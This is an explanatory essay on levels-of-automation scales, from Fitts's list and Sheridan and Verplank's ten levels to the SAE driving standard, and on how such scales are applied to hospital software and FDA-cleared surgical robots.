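# Levels-of-automation scales applied to professional decisions in medicine, law and valuation

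## Where levels of automation came from

A level of automation is a rank that describes how a task is divided between a machine and a person. A typical scale runs from the person doing everything to the machine deciding and acting without human involvement. At the ranks in between, they share the decision; for instance, the machine proposes an action and a person approves it. Engineers devised the best-known early scale for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Specialists in aviation and in process control (the running of power stations, refineries and chemical plants) adopted the idea, and the car industry later made its own version for driving. Writers on medicine, law and, more loosely, property valuation have since used it to describe software that reads scans, drafts legal documents or estimates house prices. Those decisions are rather different from steering a submersible, and many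 of the problems with the borrowed scales stem from the purposes of the originals.

### Dividing the work

The older question is which jobs to give to a machine at all. In 1951 ten psychologists working under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University addressed it for the United States Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning a new air traffic control system. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), described four possible arrangements. In the first, machines would run everything, and people would only build and repair them. In the second, machines would still run everything, but people would watch and take over in emergencies. In the third, semi-automatic equipment would do most of the work, and people would perform certain critical functions. In the fourth, controllers would keep doing the critical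 work themselves, with better displays and computers to help them. The four run from most to least automated and so form a crude scale, though the group offered them only to illustrate the range of possibilities.

To help choose between people and machines, the group drew up two lists, which engineers still call Fitts's list. In 1951, people were better at detecting faint light and sound, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. Some of these claims rested on measurement. After experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots, the pilots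 took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments; an autopilot would have begun much sooner. The group conceded that other claims were little better than informed opinion, and that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build.

Fitts and colleagues used "judgement" to mean drawing on past cases that resemble the present one without matching it, which they thought no machine of their day could do. Their example was an experienced controller facing an emergency unlike any he has seen. A valuer who prices a house from the sales of roughly similar houses is doing much the same thing.

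The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* treats the list as obviously out of date, because sensors and computers now outperform people in several of its categories, and notes that international meetings on the subject have failed to agree on a replacement. H. E. Price in 1985 and J. Sharit in 1997 objected that the list was too general and gave no quantities. A more basic objection is that such a list assumes a job can be divided into separate functions, each assigned to either a person or a machine. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) summarises the argument of Johnson and colleagues that many joint activities cannot be divided so cleanly, and that designers should support the ways people and machines depend on each other. The cruder rules that engineers have used in practice do not solve this problem. One is to automate whatever the technology allows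 and leave the rest to people, and another is to choose whichever is cheaper. Neither considers what the resulting job is like to do.

The group's warning about having people monitor machines has lasted better. People who sit inactive for long periods become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. A person who has to take over in an emergency also needs to know the current traffic picture and how it looked shortly before, so he has to stay as well informed as if he were in charge all along. Fitts and colleagues therefore recommended that machines monitor people instead, with equipment that makes it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They also noted that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some of his skill at flying by hand. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to dispute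 the claim that people are poor monitors, and wrote in his foreword that research could settle it.

### Supervisory control

Industry largely did the opposite. By 1983, when the National Research Council published *Supervisory Control Systems*, a survey of research needs in the field, automation had for fifteen years been creating jobs in which operators had very high responsibility and very little to do. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A person sets goals for a device that has its own sensors, motors and computer. The device then makes its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions, while the person watches from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes the controls. In an account published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the supervisor's work consists of planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems,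 intervening, and learning from the experience.

The idea suited work on the seabed in the 1970s. Divers were reaching the limits of how deep they could work, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. The alternative was a teleoperator, a vehicle with cameras and mechanical arms that a person controls from the surface. But the arms were clumsy, the water was often murky and signals arrived late. Many tasks differed each time, which ruled out fixed automation, and no robot could yet do them alone. So researchers proposed adding a modest amount of computing to the arm and leaving the planning to the person.

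T. L. Brooks, then writing a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was developing a system of this sort called SUPERMAN. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided the remote arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and put together a short program that made the arm grip the nut, give it half a turn and pull. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on its thread, and the arm let go, wound back and turned again. If the resistance was lower, the nut was free, and the computer returned control to the operator. The operator could also take over the arm at any moment by pulling on the control stick. In this scheme, the person decided that the nut should come off and what would count as success, while the computer decided after each pull whether to give it another turn.

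### The ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank's scale ranks ten ways of dividing a single decision between a person and a computer. It is one part of *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), their 188-page review of that whole field. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed the scale to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that it gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but according to the same textbook, Sheridan and Verplank had never intended it to.

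| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the decision | Finds the options, chooses one and orders it |
| 2 | Helps to find the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Helps to find the options and recommends one | Chooses, and may ignore the recommendation |
| 4 | Chooses an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Chooses an action and carries it out on approval | Must approve, or nothing happens |
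| 6 | Chooses an action and gives ample notice before carrying it out | Can stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know | Learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | None |

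Suppose a remotely operated arm meets a seized valve on a pipe. At level 1, the operator thinks of the options (using more force, cutting the pipe, leaving it alone) and picks one, and the arm carries it out. At level 2, the computer lists the options, and at level 3 it marks one as the best. At level 4, it shows a single proposal, which the operator can accept or reject. He still formally makes the decision, but he may never have seen the alternatives.

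The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the largest on the scale, because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the operator is called away from the console at level 5, the cut does not happen, since nobody has approved it. At level 6 the cut goes ahead in his absence. He can still veto it, but only if he has enough time and is paying attention. From level 7 upwards he has no say before the arm cuts the pipe, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what he is told afterwards. At level 10 he no longer decides whether there is a job to do.

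Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), argues that the scale has a gap between levels 6 and 7 and fills it with a level 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and does it at once, without allowing a veto. This level is for emergencies that leave no time for an objection but in which an unannounced action would confuse the operator.

Readers of later literature have to find out which table a level number comes from. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworded the ten levels and applied them separately to four stages of automation, from gathering information to carrying out an action. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reproduces their table, and *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* adapts it. Level 1 in this table means no help from the computer, whereas in the 1978 table the computer still carried out the order.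 Level 3 changed from a recommendation to a shortlist. Level 6 gives the person a restricted time to object, where Sheridan and Verplank had allowed plenty, so a "level 6" system could be a good deal more forgiving under the 1978 table.

The numbers in both versions are also only ranks. The distance from 2 to 3 is not necessarily equal to the distance from 5 to 6, so an average of several levels has no clear meaning. The levels do not measure how good the computer's choices are, so a level 7 system would still be at level 7 if it chose at random.

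### Cockpits and control rooms

The scale spread to other industries. Inagaki reports that engineers still use levels of automation in aviation, railways, cars, nuclear power and industrial plants. PetroWiki, an online reference work for petroleum engineers, gives a revised version of Sheridan and Verplank's table to readers considering how far to automate their operations. One writer in aviation and another in process control changed how people thought about the scale.

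Charles Billings, a physician who worked on aviation safety at NASA, based his account of cockpit automation on the pilot's responsibility in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) and later writings. He argued that because pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight, they must be in command. They can command only if they are involved in what is going on, and they can be involved only if the automation keeps them informed. Billings also placed automation on a scale, from flying by hand to fully autonomous operation. Towards the automated end, he distinguished management by consent, in which the automation acts once the pilot has agreed, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot objects. These closely resemble Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 and 6. But Sheridan and Verplank described what the person does and left open who is responsible for the result, whereas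 Billings started from that responsibility and worked out what the person must be able to do.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined whether people can in fact supervise an automated system and take over when it fails. She wrote mainly about process plants. She began with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, which tends to include the hardest ones. Those tasks usually include watching the system and stepping in when it fails.

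Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may have lost this skill, and he has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of monitors who had once run the process by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who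 has to step in within seconds lacks that knowledge.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making the operator write down readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, because it is used precisely for deciding faster than he does and taking more into account. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because if the computer was installed to make up for inadequate human judgement, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should reject any of its decisions.

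She proposed modest remedies, starting with some hands-on control for operators in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Where a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, she suggested that the computer use methods and a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training.

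*Ironies of Automation* is a brief paper that argues from earlier studies and industrial cases and reports no experiment of its own. Some of its points are specific to control rooms. A lawyer checking a draft contract does not have to damp an oscillation, and the half-hour limit concerns people watching a display for a rare event, which is not much like reading one report after another. The points about lost practice, and about checking a machine that may make better decisions than the person checking it, do not depend on the control-room setting. Later experiments on human performance have tested some of these points.

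### From control tasks to professional decisions

Brooks's arm could test whether a nut was off its bolt by pulling on it, and a fault in the plant that Bainbridge's operator monitored would eventually show up as overheating. Professional decisions seldom come with such a test. No instrument measures the market value of a house. A later sale shows only what one buyer paid on one day, and two competent valuers may have given different figures beforehand without either making a mistake. Judges disagree about the same facts and the same statute, which is part of the reason courts of appeal exist. In medicine, a biopsy can show whether a growth was malignant, but not whether a frail patient of eighty should have had the operation. Because such decisions rest on judgement that others can reasonably contest, a reviewer, the professional who checks a machine's output and accepts, changes or rejects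 it, often has no agreed answer to check it against.

A professional also makes the decision as a licensed person or, in a judge's case, as the holder of an office. Pilots are licensed too, but doctors, lawyers and valuers give opinions under their own names, and people who had no part in forming those opinions act on them. A surgeon operates based on a radiologist's report, and a bank lends against a valuation, perhaps without ever speaking to the valuer. The surgeon and the bank rely on the person who wrote the document as well as on its contents.

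The law attaches consequences to that reliance, using terms that have no counterpart among the ten levels. Authority is the recognised power to make a decision that binds or affects others, such as a judge's power to give judgment. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and is separate from professional discipline, which can end in the loss of a licence. The standard of care is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent professional in the circumstances, and courts usually apply it before finding a professional liable for a careless mistake. The level number determines none of these. A radiologist who approves a computer's report at level 5 may carry the same liability as one who wrote the whole report. A clerk without judicial power who approves a computer's draft judgment at that level has not given judgment.

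## How a scale assigns a level to a system

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels cover a single decision, but a working system usually also collects facts beforehand and carries something out afterwards. The computer's share of the work can be large at one stage and small at the next. Some later scales therefore give each stage its own level, while others apply a few fixed questions to the whole task and assign it a single number. The professions have since borrowed from both designs.

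### Four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a simplified account of how a person handles information, with four steps: taking it in, making sense of it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A machine can take over some or all of each step, which gives four stages of automation.

Information acquisition covers sensing and recording. At a low level of automation, a machine points a radar or a camera where someone tells it to. At a higher level, it sorts the incoming information, for instance by listing the most urgent items first. Near the top of the scale, it filters the information, and the person sees only what the filter lets through.

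Information analysis covers inference. At a lower level, a system extends a trend into the near future, for example by predicting the path an aircraft will follow if nobody changes its course. At a higher level, it combines many measurements into a single score.

Decision selection is choosing among possible actions, and action implementation is carrying out the action that the person or the computer chose. A photocopier can automate this last stage. Someone who has already decided to make ten stapled copies can collate and staple the pages by hand, or press a button and let the machine do it.

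The ten levels fit the decision stage best, since they describe options, suggestions and vetoes. For the acquisition and analysis stages, Parasuraman and colleagues described only a range from low to high, with a few points marked on it. A "high" level of filtering therefore does not correspond exactly to any of the ten levels.

This model describes a system with four ranks, which can differ widely. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, give the example of software that carries out by itself an action the user has chosen (level 10), then only suggests what the result might mean (level 4).

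### Choosing the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues meant designers to use the model to choose levels as well as describe them. Designers first decide which of the four stages to automate and give each a provisional level. They then consider how a person would perform with the system at those levels, and adjust the levels accordingly. Next, they consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be, and adjust the levels again. They may repeat these steps several times, and may end with a range of acceptable levels for a stage instead of one.

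The procedure starts with human performance, under four headings. Mental workload is the effort the job takes, which automation can increase if the machine is awkward to set up or hard to interpret. Situation awareness is the person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Complacency is the failure to check a machine that is nearly always right. Skill degradation is the loss of abilities the person no longer practises, which had worried both Fitts and Bainbridge.

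The order in which a designer considers reliability and human performance can affect the level chosen. Suppose software picks the right action 99 times in 100. A designer who starts from reliability has a good case for letting it act alone. One who starts from human performance has to ask what the operator could do the hundredth time, after months without making such a choice and perhaps without knowing how the situation arose. If the operator could do very little, the designer has a reason to choose a lower level, however good the software is. The software's reliability and the seriousness of its errors then determine how much that reason should count, so it counts for less when the software chooses background music than when it chooses a runway.

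The procedure is a checklist with no formula. Parasuraman and colleagues gave no weights for trading a lighter workload against a loss of skill, so two competent teams could follow every step and choose different levels. The procedure also relies on the assumption, which researchers dispute, that a level predicts how people will perform.

The top of the scale should not be treated as the goal. In *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024) make this point about AI systems under the European Union's AI Act. They argue that the level should suit the setting and allow the person and the machine to perform well together, which the highest available level may not do. They cite Miller's argument that software that recommends an answer may make deciding harder for the user than software that sets out the evidence for and against the options.

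### Air traffic control as a profile

Parasuraman and colleagues worked through the example of air traffic control, drawing on the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), which Wickens and Parasuraman had helped to edit. A controller's main job is to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. When two are on course to pass too close, somebody has to notice, choose a manoeuvre and tell a pilot to fly it. The recommended profile for such a high-risk task is roughly as follows.

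| Stage | Level | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High, if reliable | Software collects each aircraft's position and height and labels it on the screen |
| Information analysis | High, if reliable | Software projects the flight paths and marks pairs that will come too close |
| Decision selection | Low, and no higher than level 4 | Software suggests one manoeuvre, and the controller decides |
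| Action implementation | Can be high once the controller has decided | One key press sends the instruction to the aircraft |

The first two ranks are high because software tracks and projects dozens of flight paths faster than a person can, leaving the controller more attention for the aircraft that need it. If a projection is wrong, the controller still has a chance to notice the error before any aircraft changes course. The condition about reliability matters, though, because a controller cannot consider an aircraft that the software fails to show.

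The decision rank is low because a wrong decision could cause a collision, and because people in the system know things the software may not. The National Research Council singled out the ability of controllers, dispatchers and pilots to solve problems together and negotiate as a human strength worth preserving. For example, a pilot may refuse a turn because a thunderstorm is in the way. The controller then has to find another manoeuvre, and will do that better after choosing manoeuvres all day.

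In this profile, action can be highly automated only because the decision is not. Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers who let the computer make risky decisions to leave some of the action to a person. A controller who has to send the instruction himself has another chance to notice if it is wrong. The acceptable level at one stage therefore depends on the level at another, so designers cannot set the four ranks separately and add them up.

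The profile also covers only one function of the control room. Passing an aircraft to the next sector's controller is routine, and a designer could reasonably automate both the decision and the action. A whole air traffic control system would need a separate profile for each function.

### Ten fixed combinations

Mica Endsley and David Kaber published a scheme that lies between a profile and a single number in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (1999). They divided the work into four functions: monitoring the system's state, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, and numbered ten of the resulting combinations.

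| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision-making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
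| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision-making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Anyone who knows the level can look up who does what, which makes it more useful than a bare number. But the scheme includes only ten of the 81 possible combinations of four functions with three possible assignments each. Some of the missing combinations make little practical sense, but others describe ordinary software, such as a program that monitors by itself, raises an alarm and leaves everything else to the person.

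The order of the levels is also debatable. At level 6, the person and the computer share in selecting an option. At level 7, the person alone selects, but only from the computer's list. At level 8, the person can again contribute options, but the computer selects. Whether a person has more say at level 7 or level 8 depends on whether it matters more to draw up the list or to choose from it, and either order can be defended.

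Kaber himself later reviewed the criticisms of such schemes. One criticism, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, is that designers should not use some of the levels.

### The driving standard

The car industry instead gave each system one number. SAE International, an association of engineers in aerospace, cars and commercial vehicles, first issued its standard J3016 in January 2014. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, which it has marked for revision.

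The standard first defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, accelerating and braking, together with watching the road and responding to what happens there. The task does not include choosing the destination or deciding when to travel. SAE counts a system as driving automation only if it performs some or all of this task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it intervenes only for a moment, and systems that only warn the driver do not qualify either.

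| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
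| 4. High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Each boundary in the table corresponds to a question. If no system steers or controls speed on a sustained basis, the car is at level 0. If a system does one of these, the car is at level 1. Adaptive cruise control, for example, controls speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead. If the system does both at once, the car is at level 2. The driver at level 2 still has to watch the road and correct the system whenever it goes wrong, even when he isn't steering or using the pedals.

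At level 3, the system also watches the road. It differs from level 4 in the fallback, meaning what happens, and who takes over, when the system fails or leaves its operating conditions. Clearer wording about this distinction was the main change in the 2021 edition, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), so SAE and ISO evidently found it hard to convey.

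A level 3 system built for heavy motorway traffic signals the person in the driving seat to take over when the car approaches the end of the motorway or a sensor fails. That person may have been looking elsewhere until then, but must be ready to respond. If they don't, the car may still limit the danger, for example by stopping in its lane, but the design depends on the person taking over. A level 4 system has to bring the car to a reasonably safe stop by itself, even after a complete loss of power, so a passenger could be asleep in the back.

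The operating conditions a system is designed for, which the standard calls the operational design domain, can include the type of road, the area, the weather and the speed. A taxi that drives itself only within a mapped city centre is at level 4 however well it drives there, because level 5 requires a system to drive wherever and whenever a competent driver could. Honda was the first manufacturer to sell a level 3 car, in 2021, and Waymo was the first company to offer driverless level 4 taxis, in 2020, according to Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026) ("The SAE classification of driverless cars"). No system had reached level 5 by early 2026.

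Two of SAE's rules matter to anyone adapting its scale. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car may be at level 3 on a motorway and level 1 on the next street. The level also describes the role the design assigns to each party, regardless of what people do in practice. Cruise control is still level 1 when the driver is reading a book, so the level is not evidence that anyone is watching.

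In its summary of the 2014 edition, SAE called the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". The foreword to the current joint edition, in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, repeats SAE's rule that use of the document is "entirely voluntary" and its suitability for any purpose "the sole responsibility of the user". Correctly classifying a system as level 3 does not show that it is safe or determine who pays after a crash. Legislators who want a level to have legal consequences have to write them into a statute.

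### One hospital tool under both designs

To illustrate the difference between the two designs, suppose a hospital uses software to find beds for adults who arrive through the emergency department. The software collects waiting patients and free beds from the hospital's records, predicts which occupied beds will become free that afternoon, and proposes one bed for each patient. A bed manager accepts the proposal or picks another bed. The software then books a porter, notifies the ward and updates the record. It does not handle intensive care or maternity.

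Under the four-stage model, acquisition has a high level of automation because the software collects nearly all the information. Analysis is also high because only the software predicts discharges. Decision selection is at level 4 because the software suggests one bed and the manager decides. Action implementation is high.

The driving standard's questions are harder to apply. The software contributes to every part of the job, but it works only for certain wards, and the manager checks each allocation and deals with whatever goes wrong. The nearest match is level 2, though the fit is imperfect. A car cannot pause in traffic to ask permission for each turn of the wheel, so the standard has no level for a system that proposes an action and waits for approval. A strict reader might say that the software only informs the manager until she clicks "accept", which would put that part of its work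 outside the scale.

Now suppose that the hospital changes the tool in three ways, one at a time.

| Version of the tool | Four-stage profile | Nearest driving level |
|---|---|---|
| Original: the manager approves every bed | High, high, 4, high | 2 |
| Nurses estimate the discharge times instead of the software | High, low, 4, high | 2 |
| At night, the software allocates beds itself, reports each one, and calls a manager if it cannot cope | High, high, 7, high | 3 |
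| As above, but if it cannot cope it keeps the patient in a staffed holding area without needing the manager | High, high, 7, high | 4 |

Both scales leave out information that a person responsible for the beds would want. If nurses take over the estimates, the profile changes but the driving level stays the same. The hospital would certainly notice the difference, since a nurse who has spoken to a patient's family may know that nobody can collect him until tomorrow. If the hospital adds a holding area, the driving level rises from 3 to 4 but the profile stays the same, because none of its four stages covers what happens when the system cannot handle a situation. The profile also doesn't show that the system is restricted to certain wards.

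### What a single number leaves out

The usual ways of reducing a profile to one number, for instance to fit it in a table of products, all have problems. Averaging fails because the levels are only ranks, so the result depends on how they are numbered. Suppose "high" is written as 8, which gives the original bed tool the profile 8, 8, 4, 8 and an average of 7. A rival tool at level 6 throughout averages 6 and appears less automated. Renumbering these three levels from 4, 6 and 8 to 1, 8 and 9 would keep them in the same order. The bed tool's profile would then be 9, 9, 1, 9, which still averages 7, but the rival would average 8 and appear more automated, even though neither tool had changed.

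Using a system's highest or lowest rank avoids this problem, because renumbering the levels doesn't change which rank is highest or lowest. But the bed tool is more automated than its rival if we compare their highest ranks, and less automated if we compare their lowest. Both methods also assume that an 8 for collecting records means the same as an 8 for choosing a bed, which no rule in the four-stage model establishes.

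Some pairs of profiles have no natural order. It makes sense to call one system more automated overall if it is at least as automated as another at every stage and more automated at one. But the bed tool is higher than its rival at three stages and lower at the fourth, so we can't say which is more automated until someone decides which stage matters most. A hospital worried about its managers losing practice might choose the decision stage, while one worried about errors in its records might choose acquisition. A single scale has one such choice built in for both hospitals, usually unstated.

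People often report only the decision level. In a review of studies of AI that explains its recommendations, Ziadeh and Knoche assigned level 4 to the many systems that analysed all the data automatically and left the user only to agree or disagree. A program that suggests an answer after the user has examined the data would also be at level 4, although its user would know far more about the case. Studies at this level had conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Differences at the earlier stages may partly explain the conflict, though the studies also differed in their tasks and users.

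Another objection, according to STS Roundtable, is that a single line from manual to automatic fits only cases in which more automation means less human control. But a forecast of discharges can give a bed manager more control by showing her options she would have missed. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that the published levels had "been taken more seriously than were expected".

The level assigned to the same software also depends on where the task begins and ends. If the bed tool's task is to rank the free beds for a patient, the software does it alone and is fully automated. If the task is to place the patient, the software shares it with the manager. If the task is to run admissions, which includes deciding whether to cancel tomorrow's operations to free beds, the software is a minor aid. The time span also matters. A car whose only automation is emergency braking is at level 0 under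 the driving standard because the braking is momentary. But if the task is to avoid one collision, the same system detects the obstacle, assesses the danger, selects braking and applies it without the driver, so it ranks high at all four stages.

SAE could define the task for cars because most people broadly agree on what driving is, but it still needed pages of definitions and explicitly excluded the choice of destination. A level 5 car is therefore fully automated only in that limited sense, since a person still tells it where to go. There is no comparable agreement on where allocating a bed ends and caring for the patient begins, so a hospital offered a "level 4" bed tool needs to ask which task the vendor means.

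## Medicine: surgical robots, diagnostic software and clinical agents

Medical automation scales are based mainly on SAE's standard for driving. Most have five or six levels and reuse its terms, such as "conditional", "high" and "full" automation, though often with different meanings. SAE could define a single task, driving, and assume that a car in difficulty can usually stop, but doctors do thousands of different tasks, and stopping halfway through some of them is dangerous.

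### Six levels for surgical robots

By 2017 cars had a standard set of automation levels, but medical robots did not. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels for these robots as a starting point for discussion. The two-page editorial grew out of a 2016 meeting in Washington. It reports no test of whether two people would give the same robot the same level.

| Level | What the robot does | What the person does | Example |
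|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows commands | Directs every movement | A remotely operated arm that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or supports a movement | Keeps continuous control | An arm that resists when the surgeon steers towards a forbidden area |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs a particular task | Starts the task, watches and intervenes if necessary | Stitching along a line the surgeon has indicated |
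| 3. Conditional autonomy | Works out strategies and carries one out | Selects or approves the strategy | A powered artificial leg that senses when the wearer wants to move |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor | A robot in the position of a trainee operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | A "robotic surgeon", which in 2017 was still science fiction |

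The levels differ mainly in the kind of control the surgeon has. At level 1 she guides the needle throughout. At level 2 she shows the robot where to stitch, starts it and watches. At level 3 she approves a plan, and at level 4 she supervises a machine that makes medical decisions. Level 3 covers systems that propose an action and wait for approval. The driving standard has no level for such systems, as the example of the hospital bed tool showed.

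Yang and colleagues' scale has no equivalent of the operating conditions in the driving scale. They wrote instead of the "context for use", and observed that a level 3 robot can raise very different technical and regulatory problems in someone's home than in an operating theatre. They thought the range of medical tasks, surroundings and risks was practically limitless, and recommended sorting them into general categories as a first step. So the level alone doesn't tell a hospital whether a robot can operate on children, or on a patient with scars from earlier surgery.

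The surgical scale also doesn't treat fallback, the boundary between levels 3 and 4 in driving, as a separate question. A doctor is involved at every level up to 4, so Yang and colleagues never had to specify what the robot should do if nobody responds. This leaves a gap near the top of the scale. A robot that removes cataracts without supervision and can do nothing else would be at level 4 under the driving standard, like a taxi confined to one city centre. It fits neither of the top two surgical levels well, because a level 4 surgical robot has a supervising doctor, and Yang and colleagues construed level 5 broadly, as a machine capable of every procedure performed by a specialist such as a general surgeon.

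Yang and colleagues expected regulators to treat robots differently at higher levels. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most surgical robots through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Some future robots may instead need premarket approval, which requires much stronger evidence. In an industry survey they cited, bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. They pointed out that a robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate.

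### Robots on the American market

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, looked for every surgical robot the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. They downloaded the agency's records of 510(k) clearances and of De Novo decisions, the route for moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on sale, and searched a federal database of device identifiers. This gave 37,981 unique records. One researcher screened them by hand, discarding devices such as examination gloves and powered wheelchairs, then assessed 6,445 full documents alongside the manufacturers' websites. After she grouped the versions of each product, 49 robots remained.

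A device counted as a surgical robot only if it had a computer-controlled moving part that positioned or handled an instrument inserted into the body. This excluded radiotherapy robots because they make no incision.

Lee and colleagues then coded each robot on a revised version of Yang's scale. They defined its levels by who generates the possible actions, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. The International Electrotechnical Commission's technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 recommends describing medical equipment by the same functions, as Nagy and Haidegger (2022) explain in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*. Endsley and Kaber used nearly the same functions in 1999. The IEC report keeps the functions separate in a profile, while the surgical scale combines them into one number.

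| Level | What the robot can do | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assist while the surgeon controls every movement continuously | 42 (86%) |
| 2 | Carry out preprogrammed actions for a task the surgeon has selected | 4 (8%) |
| 3 | Propose a plan for the individual patient and carry it out once the surgeon has approved it | 3 (6%) |
| 4 and 5 | Select the plan itself and complete the whole procedure | 0 |

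The three robots at level 3 mill bone for hip and knee replacements, take samples from the prostate, and extract hair follicles for transplants. Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure as well as the level, and a mistake with a hip is clearly worse than one with a hair follicle. Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying data from clinical testing, including all three at level 3 but only 13 of the 42 at level 1. The distribution across levels seems not to have changed much since, because *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* (2026) still places most cleared robots at level 1.

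Lee and colleagues assigned each robot the level of its most autonomous capability, whereas SAE rates the feature in use. Their level 2 covers both Senhance, whose notable features include automatic camera control, and the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled water jet. The level alone therefore does not show whether a robot's automation controls the camera or cuts tissue.

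A robot's level also depends on whose scale is used. Most robotic surgery uses machines like the da Vinci system, in which the surgeon sits at a console and the robot's arms follow the surgeon's hand movements. Yang and colleagues put remotely operated robots at level 0, but Lee and colleagues' scale puts the same machines at level 1 because it reserves level 0 for surgery without a robot. Anyone who compared the two papers without reading the definitions might wrongly conclude that the robots had become more automated.

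The disagreement is wider for robots that cut bone. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts them at level 4, because once the surgeon has validated a plan and registered the patient's anatomy, the robot removes the bone by itself under supervision. Lee and colleagues coded a robot of this kind at level 3, because the surgeon may revise the plan before approving it. *Surgery 4.0* also assigns level 4 to the lasers that reshape the cornea. These would probably be at level 2 under Lee and colleagues' definitions, since the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser runs a programmed sequence. The ratings differ because *Surgery 4.0* gives most weight to who does the cutting, while Lee and colleagues' scale gives most weight to who makes the plan.

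### Grading software that diagnoses

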